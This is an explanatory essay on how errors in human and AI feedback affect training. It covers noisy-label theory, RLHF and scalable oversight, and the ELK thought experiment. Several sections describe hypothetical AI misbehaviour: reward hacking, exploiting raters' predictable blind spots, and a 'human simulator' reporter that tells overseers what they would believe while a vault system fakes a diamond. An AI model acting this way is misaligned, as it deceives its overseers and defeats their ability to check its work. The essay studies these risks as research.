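# When noisy feedback becomes an alignment problem

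## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Developers train AI systems with feedback. A person, or a program standing in for one, marks the system's answers as right or wrong, better or worse, and training makes the favored answers more likely. Some of these marks are wrong, and errors tend to be more common on harder tasks. Machine-learning researchers have long studied this problem as "noisy labels". Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry that a capable system might learn its overseers' mistakes, or exploit them, without anyone noticing.

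Zack M. Davis presents the disagreement in a short play, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. One character, Doomimir, expects powerful AI to kill everyone. He argues that because human raters make mistakes, training on their ratings pushes a model towards working out what earns a good rating instead of behaving as the raters intended. The other character, Simplicia, finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with an experimental result. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, can train on handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one and still do well, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings would then lead to everyone's death rather than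 slightly worsen a future AI system's performance. Doomimir says he has evidence for his side, but the play ends before he gives it. In the discussion that followed, the standard reply was Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human raters err in regular, predictable ways. Simplicia allows that both results might hold, for different kinds of system.

The exchange involves two readings of the problem. On the ordinary-learning reading, unreliable oversight is another case of learning from noisy labels. A rating is a measurement with some error, and the usual remedies apply: collect more ratings, ask several raters, estimate how often each one errs and correct for it, and test against a small set of carefully checked examples. Someone who holds this view can grant that the errors are large and that some follow a pattern, but still claims that they lower performance, that researchers can measure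 the loss, and that better data and statistics reduce it.

On the alignment-specific reading, noisy-label learning leaves out the main problem, which is that the student may be capable enough to predict its supervisor's errors, or to find outputs that score well because of them. More ratings from the same supervisor would then teach the errors more thoroughly. If no one can judge better than the supervisor, the errors may go unnoticed. This reading requires only that some errors survive the usual remedies and grow more serious as models improve, not that every wrong label is dangerous.

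### How feedback trains a model

A label is the answer that someone attaches to an example, such as "seven" for a picture of a seven or "safe" for a piece of code. In supervised learning, training adjusts a model's internal settings until its predictions closely match the labels on many examples. The person or model that supplies the feedback is the supervisor, and the model that learns from it is the student. Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so the student is trained to match the wrong ones too.

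In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number for it, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. This doesn't require a correct answer for each example. The model's way of choosing outputs is called its policy. Designers want good work, but they have to train on a measured score, the proxy reward, and a higher score doesn't always mean better work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

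Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) joins the two kinds of training. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. In the first, people judge outputs from a model that can already produce text, often by picking the better of two. If $x_i$ is the output, $\mathcal{H}$ the human and $\epsilon_i$ some random noise, the feedback is

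$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i).$$

The second step uses supervised learning to fit a reward model $\hat{r}$, which predicts those judgments and so can score far more outputs than people have time to read. The third step uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\hat{r}(x) + \lambda(x)\right],$$

that is, the average predicted score of the policy's own outputs, with a correction $\lambda$ that typically penalises the policy for straying far from the model it started as.

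The formulas are simplified, as Casper and colleagues warn, but they show where errors can enter. The term $\epsilon_i$ covers accidents, such as a slip of the mouse. Errors that follow from who the evaluator is and what the output looks like are part of $f$ itself, so a reward model that predicts $f$ well will reproduce them. The average in the third step is taken over whatever the policy currently produces, rather than over a fixed set of examples as in ordinary supervised learning, so the policy can drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

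The supervisor can be a person or an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a fast-spreading practice of using a cheaper AI system as a judge or reward model during training and as a monitor once the trained system is in use. These AI supervisors can cover vastly more cases than people can, but they are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically less capable than the system they oversee, so the question of supervisor error applies to them too.

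Casper and colleagues also sort the problems with human feedback by whether better technique could fix them, and their division roughly matches the one between the two readings. They call mistakes tractable when they come from limited time, attention or care. They call a problem fundamental if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. Fundamental problems include people's poor judgment of hard tasks, even with full information and plenty of time, and models' ability to mislead people into giving good marks. They describe the boundary as soft, though, and add that many of RLHF's problems are old ones in machine learning.

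### Scalable oversight, the problem and the methods

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the name scalable oversight for the problem of training a system when properly checking its results takes too long to do often. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. So the robot trains on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these track the real aim imperfectly. The designers in this example know what a good result is, or could find out with enough time.

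Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis from the cost of supervision to the supervisor's competence. They describe the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us", where a supervisor with unlimited time might still reach the wrong verdict. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) frames the problem as how to supply accurate supervision during training for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Cost and competence call for different remedies. A bigger budget would help the office robot's designers a good deal, but it would do much less for a reviewer who cannot follow the proof he is checking.

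Confusingly, "scalable oversight" is also the name for a family of methods. Bowman and colleagues describe scalable oversight techniques, including debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge, and schemes in which one model points out flaws in another's work. Ansh, in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, uses the term only for approaches that make the supervisor stronger, and contrasts them with training a strong student to generalise correctly from a weak supervisor's imperfect labels. Ansh argues that both address the same problem and that researchers should mix them freely.

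The double meaning matters when someone asks whether scalable oversight exists in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production, but this concerns the methods. The problem exists wherever people judge or train an AI system on work they cannot fully or easily check, and both readings concern this broader sense.

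### Two reviewers with the same error rate

Suppose a company wants a model to review code patches, the small changes that programmers submit to a larger program. It has 1,000 past patches, and 200 of them share a security flaw. These 200 put whatever a user types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Two human reviewers have each judged all 1,000 patches, and each got 200 verdicts wrong, an error rate of 20%.

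The erratic reviewer makes random errors. Every patch has the same one-in-five chance of a wrong verdict, whatever it contains, so nothing about the patch or the verdict predicts her mistakes. She passes about 40 of the 200 patches with the database flaw and misjudges about 160 of the other 800. The reviewer with the blind spot makes systematic errors, which recur on a recognisable kind of input, so anyone who knew the pattern could predict them. He passes all 200 patches with the flaw and judges the other 800 correctly. Similar mistakes happen in practice. Casper and colleagues cite work in which people missed security vulnerabilities that AI code assistants had introduced.

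Suppose a student learns from each reviewer. Each student has plenty of examples, starts with no knowledge of database flaws, and gives the verdict its reviewer gives most often for each kind of patch. The erratic reviewer rejects patches with database flaws four times in five, so her student always rejects them and becomes more reliable than she is. The other reviewer never rejects them, so neither does his student. A majority vote also reduces errors if the reviewers are erratic and independent, with three of them wrong on about 10% of patches, but three reviewers who share the blind spot are still wrong on 20%.

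Systematic error is not always worse than random error. If a reviewer grades every patch one mark too low, the error is systematic, but the order of the patches survives and a student can still learn from it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models on graded ratings, found that a uniform shift in the ratings barely changed performance on clean validation data, because the models' learned cut-offs between grades made up for it. Random corruption lowered performance progressively. Clustering does not always make errors more harmful either. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compared errors clustered around the hardest cases with randomly placed errors at a closely matched rate. On its small classification datasets, the clustered errors were not significantly more harmful, and in two comparisons they did slightly less harm, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points.

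The effect of an error depends partly on the student. According to *SIMIT* (2026), two sources of supervision with the same error rate can have different effects, because wrong labels reinforce the student's failures when they fall where it already fails. In reinforcement learning, the effect also depends on whether the policy can turn the error into reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty automatic checkers, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy cannot do this. The blind spot in the code example looks exploitable, since patches with the flaw get full marks and may well be quicker to write than safe ones.

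### Learning the task, learning the errors, and being able to tell

To find out whether the student learns the task, we measure its accuracy against the true answers. Rolnick and colleagues did this for their image classifiers, using test pictures whose labels were free of the added noise. Whether the student learns the supervisor's errors is a different question, and overall accuracy isn't enough to answer it. Two students could each judge 850 of the 1,000 patches correctly, one with 150 mistakes scattered over every kind of patch and the other with 150 mistakes that all involve database flaws. If a company deployed the second student, an attacker could find this weakness and exploit it repeatedly. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the cases the supervisor got wrong and count how often each student agrees with him.

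That requires knowing which cases he got wrong, and it's unclear whether anyone could tell. Suppose the company has only the verdicts of the reviewer with the blind spot and uses them to grade two students. One copies him exactly, and the other has somehow learned to catch the flaw.

| Student | Score against the reviewer's verdicts | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewer | 1,000 | 800 |
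| Catches the flaw | 800 | 1,000 |

The worse student scores higher on the only test available. Random error is easier to detect than a shared blind spot, even without knowing the correct answers. Two independent erratic reviewers would disagree on about 32% of the patches, which shows that at least one of them is making mistakes, but two reviewers with the same blind spot would agree on all 1,000, so comparing their judgments would not reveal their errors.

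Researchers can get round this in an experiment by having better judges check the results. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra in 2021, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts assess their success only at the end of each round. The experts can see errors that the participants missed, so the experimenters find out whether the oversight worked. The participants have no straightforward way to be certain of any single decision, and Bowman and colleagues expect people to be in the same position with more capable models.

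*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out alignment research, optimisation during training will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is a prediction based on how training works, not a measured result. If it is right, a fall in detected errors could mean either that the agents have improved or that the remaining errors are ones reviewers miss, and reviewers could not tell which from their own records.

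## When do errors in labels average out?

The ordinary-learning reading starts from a theorem in Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), which studies how a program can learn a yes-or-no rule from a teacher who sometimes gives the wrong answer. Their example is a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling. They sometimes miss a stash, or blame an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in his bag.

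Angluin and Laird assume that each verdict is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, regardless of what the traveller looks like or which other verdicts are wrong. They also assume that $\eta$ is below one half, since at one half the verdicts would be no more accurate than coin tosses. The official has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts.

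To see why this works, take a rule that misjudges a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a verdict either when the rule is wrong and the inspectors are right, or when the rule is right and the inspectors are wrong. The chance of a disagreement is therefore

$$p = d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

For the correct rule $d$ is zero, so it disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the verdicts, and every other rule disagrees more often as long as $\eta$ is below one half. If 30% of verdicts are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that misjudges a fifth of all travellers disagrees with 38%. Noise has shrunk the gap between the two rules from 20 percentage points to 8.

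So the official only has to measure a small gap precisely enough. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, which means that halving the gap quadruples the examples needed. Suppose the official has $N$ candidate rules and wants one that misjudges at most a share $\epsilon$ of travellers, with at most a probability $\delta$ of ending up with something worse. The argument shows that

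$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

verdicts are enough. The price of noise is the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. In the customs example the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of wrong verdicts | Factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ | Verdicts that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 576 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
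| 30% | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 45% | 100 | 57,565 |

If every verdict were correct, the official could use a stricter method that throws out any rule that disagrees even once. This method needs only about 55 verdicts, fewer than the top row, but a single wrong verdict can make it throw out the correct rule. The fewest-disagreements method needs more verdicts but still works when some of them are wrong. It also needs only about 60% more verdicts when the list of candidates grows from a thousand rules to a million.

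The official can estimate $\eta$ from the data. The main drawback is that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, although Angluin and Laird give a fast algorithm for one important family of logical rules.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend the idea to neural networks and to more than two categories. They consider $K$ categories, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, and networks whose probability estimates converge on the true probabilities. They prove that these networks approach the best achievable accuracy as data grows, without any cleaning of the data, provided that fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are wrong. This threshold is one half for two categories, as before, and 90% for ten. If 89% of labels are wrong with ten categories, the correct label is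 still the most common, at 11%, because each of the nine wrong ones has just under 10%. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, and a real dataset may be far from that limit.

### Correcting for known error rates

Supervisors often make one kind of mistake more than another. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of safe code patches and passes 30% of unsafe ones, and the company knows both figures because experts have checked a sample of his work. The company can then change the training penalty so that his errors cancel on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out this correction in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013).

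Write $\ell_s$ for the penalty that the student's answer would receive if the patch were safe, and $\ell_u$ for the penalty if it were unsafe. Ordinary training uses $\ell_s$ whenever the reviewer's verdict is "safe". The corrected version uses

$$\frac{0.7\,\ell_s - 0.1\,\ell_u}{0.6}$$

for a "safe" verdict and

$$\frac{0.9\,\ell_u - 0.3\,\ell_s}{0.6}$$

for an "unsafe" one. A patch that really is safe gets a "safe" verdict 90% of the time and an "unsafe" one 10% of the time. Weight the two formulas accordingly and the $\ell_u$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell_s$. For a patch that really is unsafe, the same sum gives exactly $\ell_u$. On average, then, the student gets the training that perfect labels would have given it, and nobody has had to find a single wrong verdict.

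In general, if $\rho_y$ is the chance that an item of true class $y$ gets the wrong label, and $\bar{y}$ is the other class, the corrected penalty for an observed label $y$ is

$$\tilde{\ell}(y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{\bar{y}})\,\ell(y) - \rho_y\,\ell(\bar{y})}{1-\rho_y-\rho_{\bar{y}}}.$$

The denominator is 0.6 in the example. It shrinks towards zero as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. The corrected penalties then vary more from one example to the next, so the student needs more data to average them out.

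If nobody knows the error rates, engineers can instead try to guess which labels are wrong and give them less weight. Google Research's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* describes a method in which a second network, MentorNet, weights the examples used to train the main network, the student. MentorNet bases each weight on the student's training loss, which measures how badly the student's prediction fits the label. Training then favors the examples with high weights, which tend to have correct labels, and blends pairs of examples so that the student is less likely to memorize the bad ones. Google Research points out that the weights are approximations, because nobody knows which labels are correct. This is a modest problem when errors are scattered, because scattered errors are hard to fit and so produce a high loss. But a student can fit a systematic error as easily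 as a true pattern, so a method based on training loss would probably give the mislabeled examples high weights.

### Eleven votes

The other obvious remedy is to ask more people. Suppose 11 reviewers judge the same patch, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong together, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{11-k} \approx 0.078.$$

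Eleven mediocre reviewers make one fairly good one, wrong about 8% of the time. With 21 reviewers the figure is below 3%.

If all 11 reviewers make the same mistakes, each is wrong on 30% of patches and so is the majority. Real reviewers' mistakes are probably neither identical nor fully independent. Suppose all the reviewers misjudge the same tenth of patches, and err independently on the rest, so that each is still wrong on 30% overall. The majority of 11 is then wrong on about 12% of patches. Hiring more reviewers brings this down towards 10% but never below it, because extra votes only correct the errors that reviewers make independently.

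These tools are encouraging for someone who takes the ordinary-learning reading. Human feedback could be wrong a third of the time, and a student could still become far more reliable than any of the people who trained it. A larger budget would reduce the remaining errors by paying for more labels, more reviewers, or a bigger sample for the experts to check. The supervisor only has to be right more often than wrong, and can be less capable than the student.

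### When the usual verdict is wrong

Labels have to be right more often than wrong for each recognisable kind of input, though, because a low average error rate can hide a kind for which most labels are wrong. Let $\eta(x)$ be the error rate on inputs of kind $x$. If it varies but stays below one half everywhere, the correct verdict is still the most common one for every kind, and a student with enough data can learn it. How much data is enough depends on the kind with the highest error rate. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of patches overall may be wrong on 45% of those that deal with encryption, and label errors then multiply the data needed for those patches by 100, not 1.6. Errors can therefore depend on the input without doing special damage, as *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) found when it clustered wrong labels around the hardest examples.

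When the error rate is above one half, the remedies stop helping, and some make the result worse. If each of 11 independent reviewers is wrong 70% of the time on some kind of patch, their majority vote is wrong 92% of the time. More data also makes the student more confident in the wrong verdict.

Loss correction does not fix the reviewer's blind spot either. He passed all 200 patches with the database flaw and judged the other 800 correctly. Suppose that 200 of those 800 had different flaws. He has then passed half of the 400 unsafe patches and rejected no safe ones. Even if experts estimated both error rates perfectly, the formula would turn an "unsafe" verdict into a penalty of $2\ell_u - \ell_s$ and leave a "safe" verdict at $\ell_s$. Every patch with the database flaw has a "safe" verdict, so the student still learns to pass them all. The correction only pushes it harder to reject the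 flaws that the reviewer already catches. It uses his average error rate of 50% for all unsafe patches, when his actual rate is 100% for database flaws and 0% for the others.

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the necessary information is missing. Two companies could have identical patches and identical verdicts, even though patches of a certain kind are safe at one company, where the reviewer correctly passes them, and dangerous at the other, where the reviewer wrongly passes them. Any method that uses only the patches and verdicts will reach the same conclusion at both companies, so it will be wrong at one of them. A student can do better only if it gets information from somewhere else, such as a few expert verdicts on patches of that kind, or knowledge it acquired before this training began.

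Wrong labels can still be informative. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered inputs with every label wrong, and it generalised to the original test set. This is possible if the errors are related to the truth. Someone who calls cats "dogs" and never "trucks" is always wrong about cats but still reveals something about what they look like. So the correct label doesn't always have to be the most common one. But a student that has only the labels cannot count on the errors being helpful in this way, and a reviewer who passes dangerous code as safe gives it no such hint.

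Errors can also do much more damage if somebody chooses them. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard of successful learning used in the customs example, studied a malicious error model in which an adversary controls a share $\eta$ of the examples and can pick both the input and its label. Angluin and Laird report a 1987 result by Kearns and Li that no learning algorithm can guarantee success on a very wide range of problems once $\eta$ reaches the error rate $\epsilon$ that the learner will accept. A company that wants a student to be 99% accurate can therefore tolerate malicious errors in less than 1% of the examples, whereas with enough data it could tolerate random errors in 30% or 40% of them.

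For example, two candidate rules might differ only on a rare kind of patch that makes up 1% of the total. An adversary who controls 1% of the examples can make all of them patches of that kind with the wrong verdict. The wrong verdicts then match the correct ones in number, and the student has no basis for choosing between the rules. Random errors at the same rate would be spread over all the patches, so few would fall on the rare kind.

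Tired or ignorant reviewers make errors, but nothing in ordinary labelling steers those errors to where they do the most harm, as an adversary would. This is the best answer to Kearns and Li for anyone who sees noisy feedback as an ordinary learning problem. It is a weaker answer in reinforcement learning, where the policy influences which outputs the supervisor sees.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

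Real networks train imperfectly on finite data, so the theory alone couldn't show how close they would come to these limits. Rolnick and colleagues tested this in 2017, in the experiment that Simplicia brings up. The experiment is old for the field, and its image classifiers are tiny compared with a modern language model, but it still clearly shows label errors averaging out.

Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer good examples. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept the correctly labelled pictures and, for each one, added $\alpha$ more with random labels. They then measured accuracy on a test set without the added noise. They used three standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (a much larger and harder set of photographs).

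| Collection | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | over 70% (correct answer among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST condition, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. Larger networks generally performed better. The simplest network, a perceptron, reached 40% accuracy, while the best reached 91%.

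The noisy examples in this test were repeats of the same pictures. Each picture appeared about 101 times, with an average of about 11 correct labels and 10 for each wrong digit, much like a vote among 101 unreliable labelers. Averaging also works without the repeats. When the researchers took the noisy examples from different pictures instead, the results were essentially identical, so the network must have pooled evidence across similar pictures.

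They also suggested how this happens during training. A network learns in small steps, each averaged over a batch of examples. Randomly wrong labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel, while the correct labels, being slightly more common, all pull the same way. If so, larger batches should help, and they did. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as the noise increased.

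To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The inverse-square rule from the customs example would suggest roughly 21-fold, because the share of guaranteed correct labels falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. The comparison is loose because that rule is for two categories and a different learning method, but the growth seems close to what the rule suggests.

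Evenly spread errors are an easy case, and natural errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. In a second experiment, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong labels more common than others. They favored the digits that a network most often confuses with the right one, the digits it least often confuses with the right one, or digits in a random order. A parameter $\delta$ set how uneven the noise was, from 0, where all wrong labels were equally common, to 1, where the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the level for even noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1, then dropped sharply.

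The noise in these experiments could depend on the true category but not on the individual picture, so they didn't test the effect of a labeller who reads most sevens correctly but always misreads those with a crossbar. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed no adversary, and they warn that one still needs a test set vetted by experts. The experiments needed such a test set to show that the networks had learned to read digits.

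Wrong test labels can make the worse of two models look better. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, the image classifier NASNet does better than ResNet-18 on the original test labels but worse on the corrected ones. There is no way to know this without correcting the labels.

### Does the experiment bear on alignment?

Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argued over the digit experiment. Yudkowsky argues that human raters err predictably, in which case whatever best predicts their ratings will also predict their errors. One commenter thought the experiment counted against this, because the networks had generalised well even when the errors were biased towards particular digits. The commenter concluded that predictable errors were not an obvious route to catastrophe, but still expected labelling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong.

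A critic replied that the experiment was consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because the correct label was at least as common as any other in every condition. Yudkowsky's worry is about cases where the label people choose most often is wrong. If the experiment suggests anything about those cases, it suggests that the network will learn the wrong label. The critic noted that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% at the far end of the curve, where the correct label and a wrong one were equally common.

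The first commenter replied that a network's outputs have no meaning apart from the labels people attach to them. A network that gives the most common label is therefore doing the only thing it could do, and it would be a stretch to call that evidence of danger. The commenter also argued that mislabelling a digit often, though not most of the time, is a regular and predictable error too. If such errors were as harmful as Yudkowsky suggests, performance should have worsened as they became more frequent, but it hardly changed.

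According to the critic, the test score hardly changed because the test counted only each network's top prediction. Suppose someone relabels 20% of the ones as sevens. When shown a one, a well-trained network should assign a probability of about 80% to "one" and 20% to "seven". Its top prediction is still "one", so it gets a perfect score even though it has learned the error quite accurately. The table shows what this account implies for an ideal network with unlimited data, and what would happen if the network instead picked its answer at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do.

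| Share of ones labelled "seven" | Accuracy of the top prediction | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 45% | 100% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% (a tie) | 50% |
| 55% | 0% | 45% |

On this account, the flat curve isn't evidence that the network ignored the error. The critic invoked the maxim that experimenters usually aren't measuring what they think they are. Wentworth, in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, illustrates it with an example from his time as a data scientist at a startup. The company was testing changes to its sign-up page, and occasionally one shifted click-through by about 10%. He then found in the log files that a server delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%.

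One objection to the top-prediction account is that, on its own, it predicts flat accuracy under evenly spread noise, because the correct label is always the most common one. On ImageNet, accuracy falls steadily as the share of random labels grows. One suggestion in the discussion was that the network had too little data to find the pattern under so much noise, and other results from Rolnick and colleagues support this. With enough data, networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels, and in the simulation with infinite batches accuracy didn't fall. A shortage of data therefore explains the gradual decline, while counting only the top prediction explains the sudden drop at the tie.

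Even the critic thought the experiment had little bearing on Yudkowsky's argument either way, which seems right. The two of them were really arguing about cases where a wrong label is more common than the correct one, and the experiment did not include any. Almost anyone can read handwritten digits, so an experiment on them can't show how often such cases arise when people judge difficult work.

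## Why might a capable model learn its supervisor's errors?

Unlike the networks in the digit experiment, which had no information about the people who label digits, a language model trained on much of the internet has learned a good deal about people, including the mistakes they make. The alignment-specific reading depends on whether training would lead such a model to use that knowledge.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out much of the argument that a capable model might learn its supervisor's errors. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he observes that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, although researchers seldom describe the training that way. The label "apple" on a video means that somebody said it showed an apple. A model that predicts what that person would say gives the same answers as a model that recognises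 apples, except when the person is wrong.

### Two ways to label a video

Christiano described both models in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. One labels a video by predicting what a person would call it. The other maps videos to descriptions directly, roughly as a human brain does. If a video contains only text offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple, the first model may answer "apple", because a person might take the money. The offer should not change the second model's answer, because that model isn't predicting what a person would say. If the training videos contain no bribes, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two models, but a powerful search for the video that the first model rates most apple-like would turn up bribes and threats.

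Christiano thought the outcome depends on the kind of simplicity that training favors. A search for the shortest program, regardless of how slowly that program runs, would tend to produce the model that reasons about the person. A search for small circuits, which limits computation, would tend to produce the model that reasons as a person does, presumably because recognising an apple directly takes less computation than simulating a whole labeller.

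Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, another of Christiano's essays, considers a system that learns from human labels to recognise scenes with people in them. He expects more sophisticated systems of this kind to end up reproducing the labels, including the wrong ones. He thinks it reasonable to hope that a system that learned from unlabelled data would instead pick out the scenes that really contain people, but he advises against relying on this. The essay predates today's language models, which acquire most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, so the hope deserves more weight now.

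### Predictable errors

The commenters on the digit experiment debated an argument from item 20 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that human raters make predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings will correctly predict high scores for the cases that fool them. He calls this a fact about the environment, not about the AI system. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them.

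In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre grants that a model of human ratings would be wrong in places, but asks John Wentworth why small errors in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. One of his everyday examples is a day at a theme park. Waiting in line might take up 95% of the day but only 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt.

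Wentworth also points out that item 20 only describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings. It could be true even if a system that learns from examples of happy people simply does what its developers hoped. Showing that training produces a system that pursues ratings requires a separate argument.

He argues that a capable model would probably develop a fairly human concept of happiness, even without labels, but would also learn to predict the ratings. When the ratings and happiness differ during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training reinforces the pursuit of ratings.

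Tyre objects that a model has no clear picture of the rating process early in training. It encounters individual cases, such as a penalty for stabbing someone, and "don't hurt people" is easier to learn from them than "do whatever the raters will score highly". That lesson might already have shaped the model's motives by the time it understands the raters in detail.

Tyre recognises that his hope depends on the model generalising far enough but not too far. If it generalises too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still consider birch-handled ones acceptable. If it generalises too far, it treats every penalty as evidence about the raters and no longer follows "don't hurt people" as a rule in its own right. He finds the middle outcome plausible, but neither he nor Wentworth can establish by reasoning alone how far training would make the model generalise.

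### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a cleaner, hypothetical case in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera.

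The part of the system that predicts the footage must somehow represent the swap, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, or a human simulator, which infers what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If people label every training case correctly, both fit the labels equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. They argue that if some labels are wrong, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces the mistakes.

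This holds for systematic errors but must be qualified for random ones. If a labeller sees that the diamond is gone but presses the wrong key, a simulation of what she believes would not predict that mistake.

| Training case | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Obvious theft, labeller presses the wrong key | Present | Gone | Gone |
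| Convincing fake | Present | Gone | Present |

Only the last case favors the human simulator. Even a thousand typing errors would make training noisier without giving the human simulator any advantage.

Christiano and colleagues then look for labels that would favor the direct translator. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one, while an observer checks for three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives an answer that conflicts with the operator's label.

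But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses, and match the labels again. The reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Better labels therefore require the reporter to simulate a better observer, but simulation would still match them.

This is a thought experiment designed to find failures. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, even if the case is unlikely. They also think direct translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. They give reason to think training could produce a human simulator, but they don't estimate how often it would.

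### Could the model leave out the mistakes?

A model that can predict people's mistakes may still not be able to work out what they want. If it can predict that a reviewer will overlook database flaws, it could disregard his verdicts on them, but it would still have to infer what he would have wanted. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers an idealized version of this problem. A system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations must find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

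More data can't help, because the table already contains everything the person would do. A perfect model of the table would imitate the person perfectly, but do no better. To do better, the system needs a model of mistakes to identify which behavior to discard. Researchers have tended to use simple models, such as assuming that people choose at random but lean towards better options. Christiano thinks this is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

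A system that separates people's wishes from their mistakes incorrectly can predict their behavior as well as one that separates them correctly, so accurate predictions don't show that the separation is right. *what does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* also concludes that good predictions of human behavior are no reason to expect good inferences about human values.

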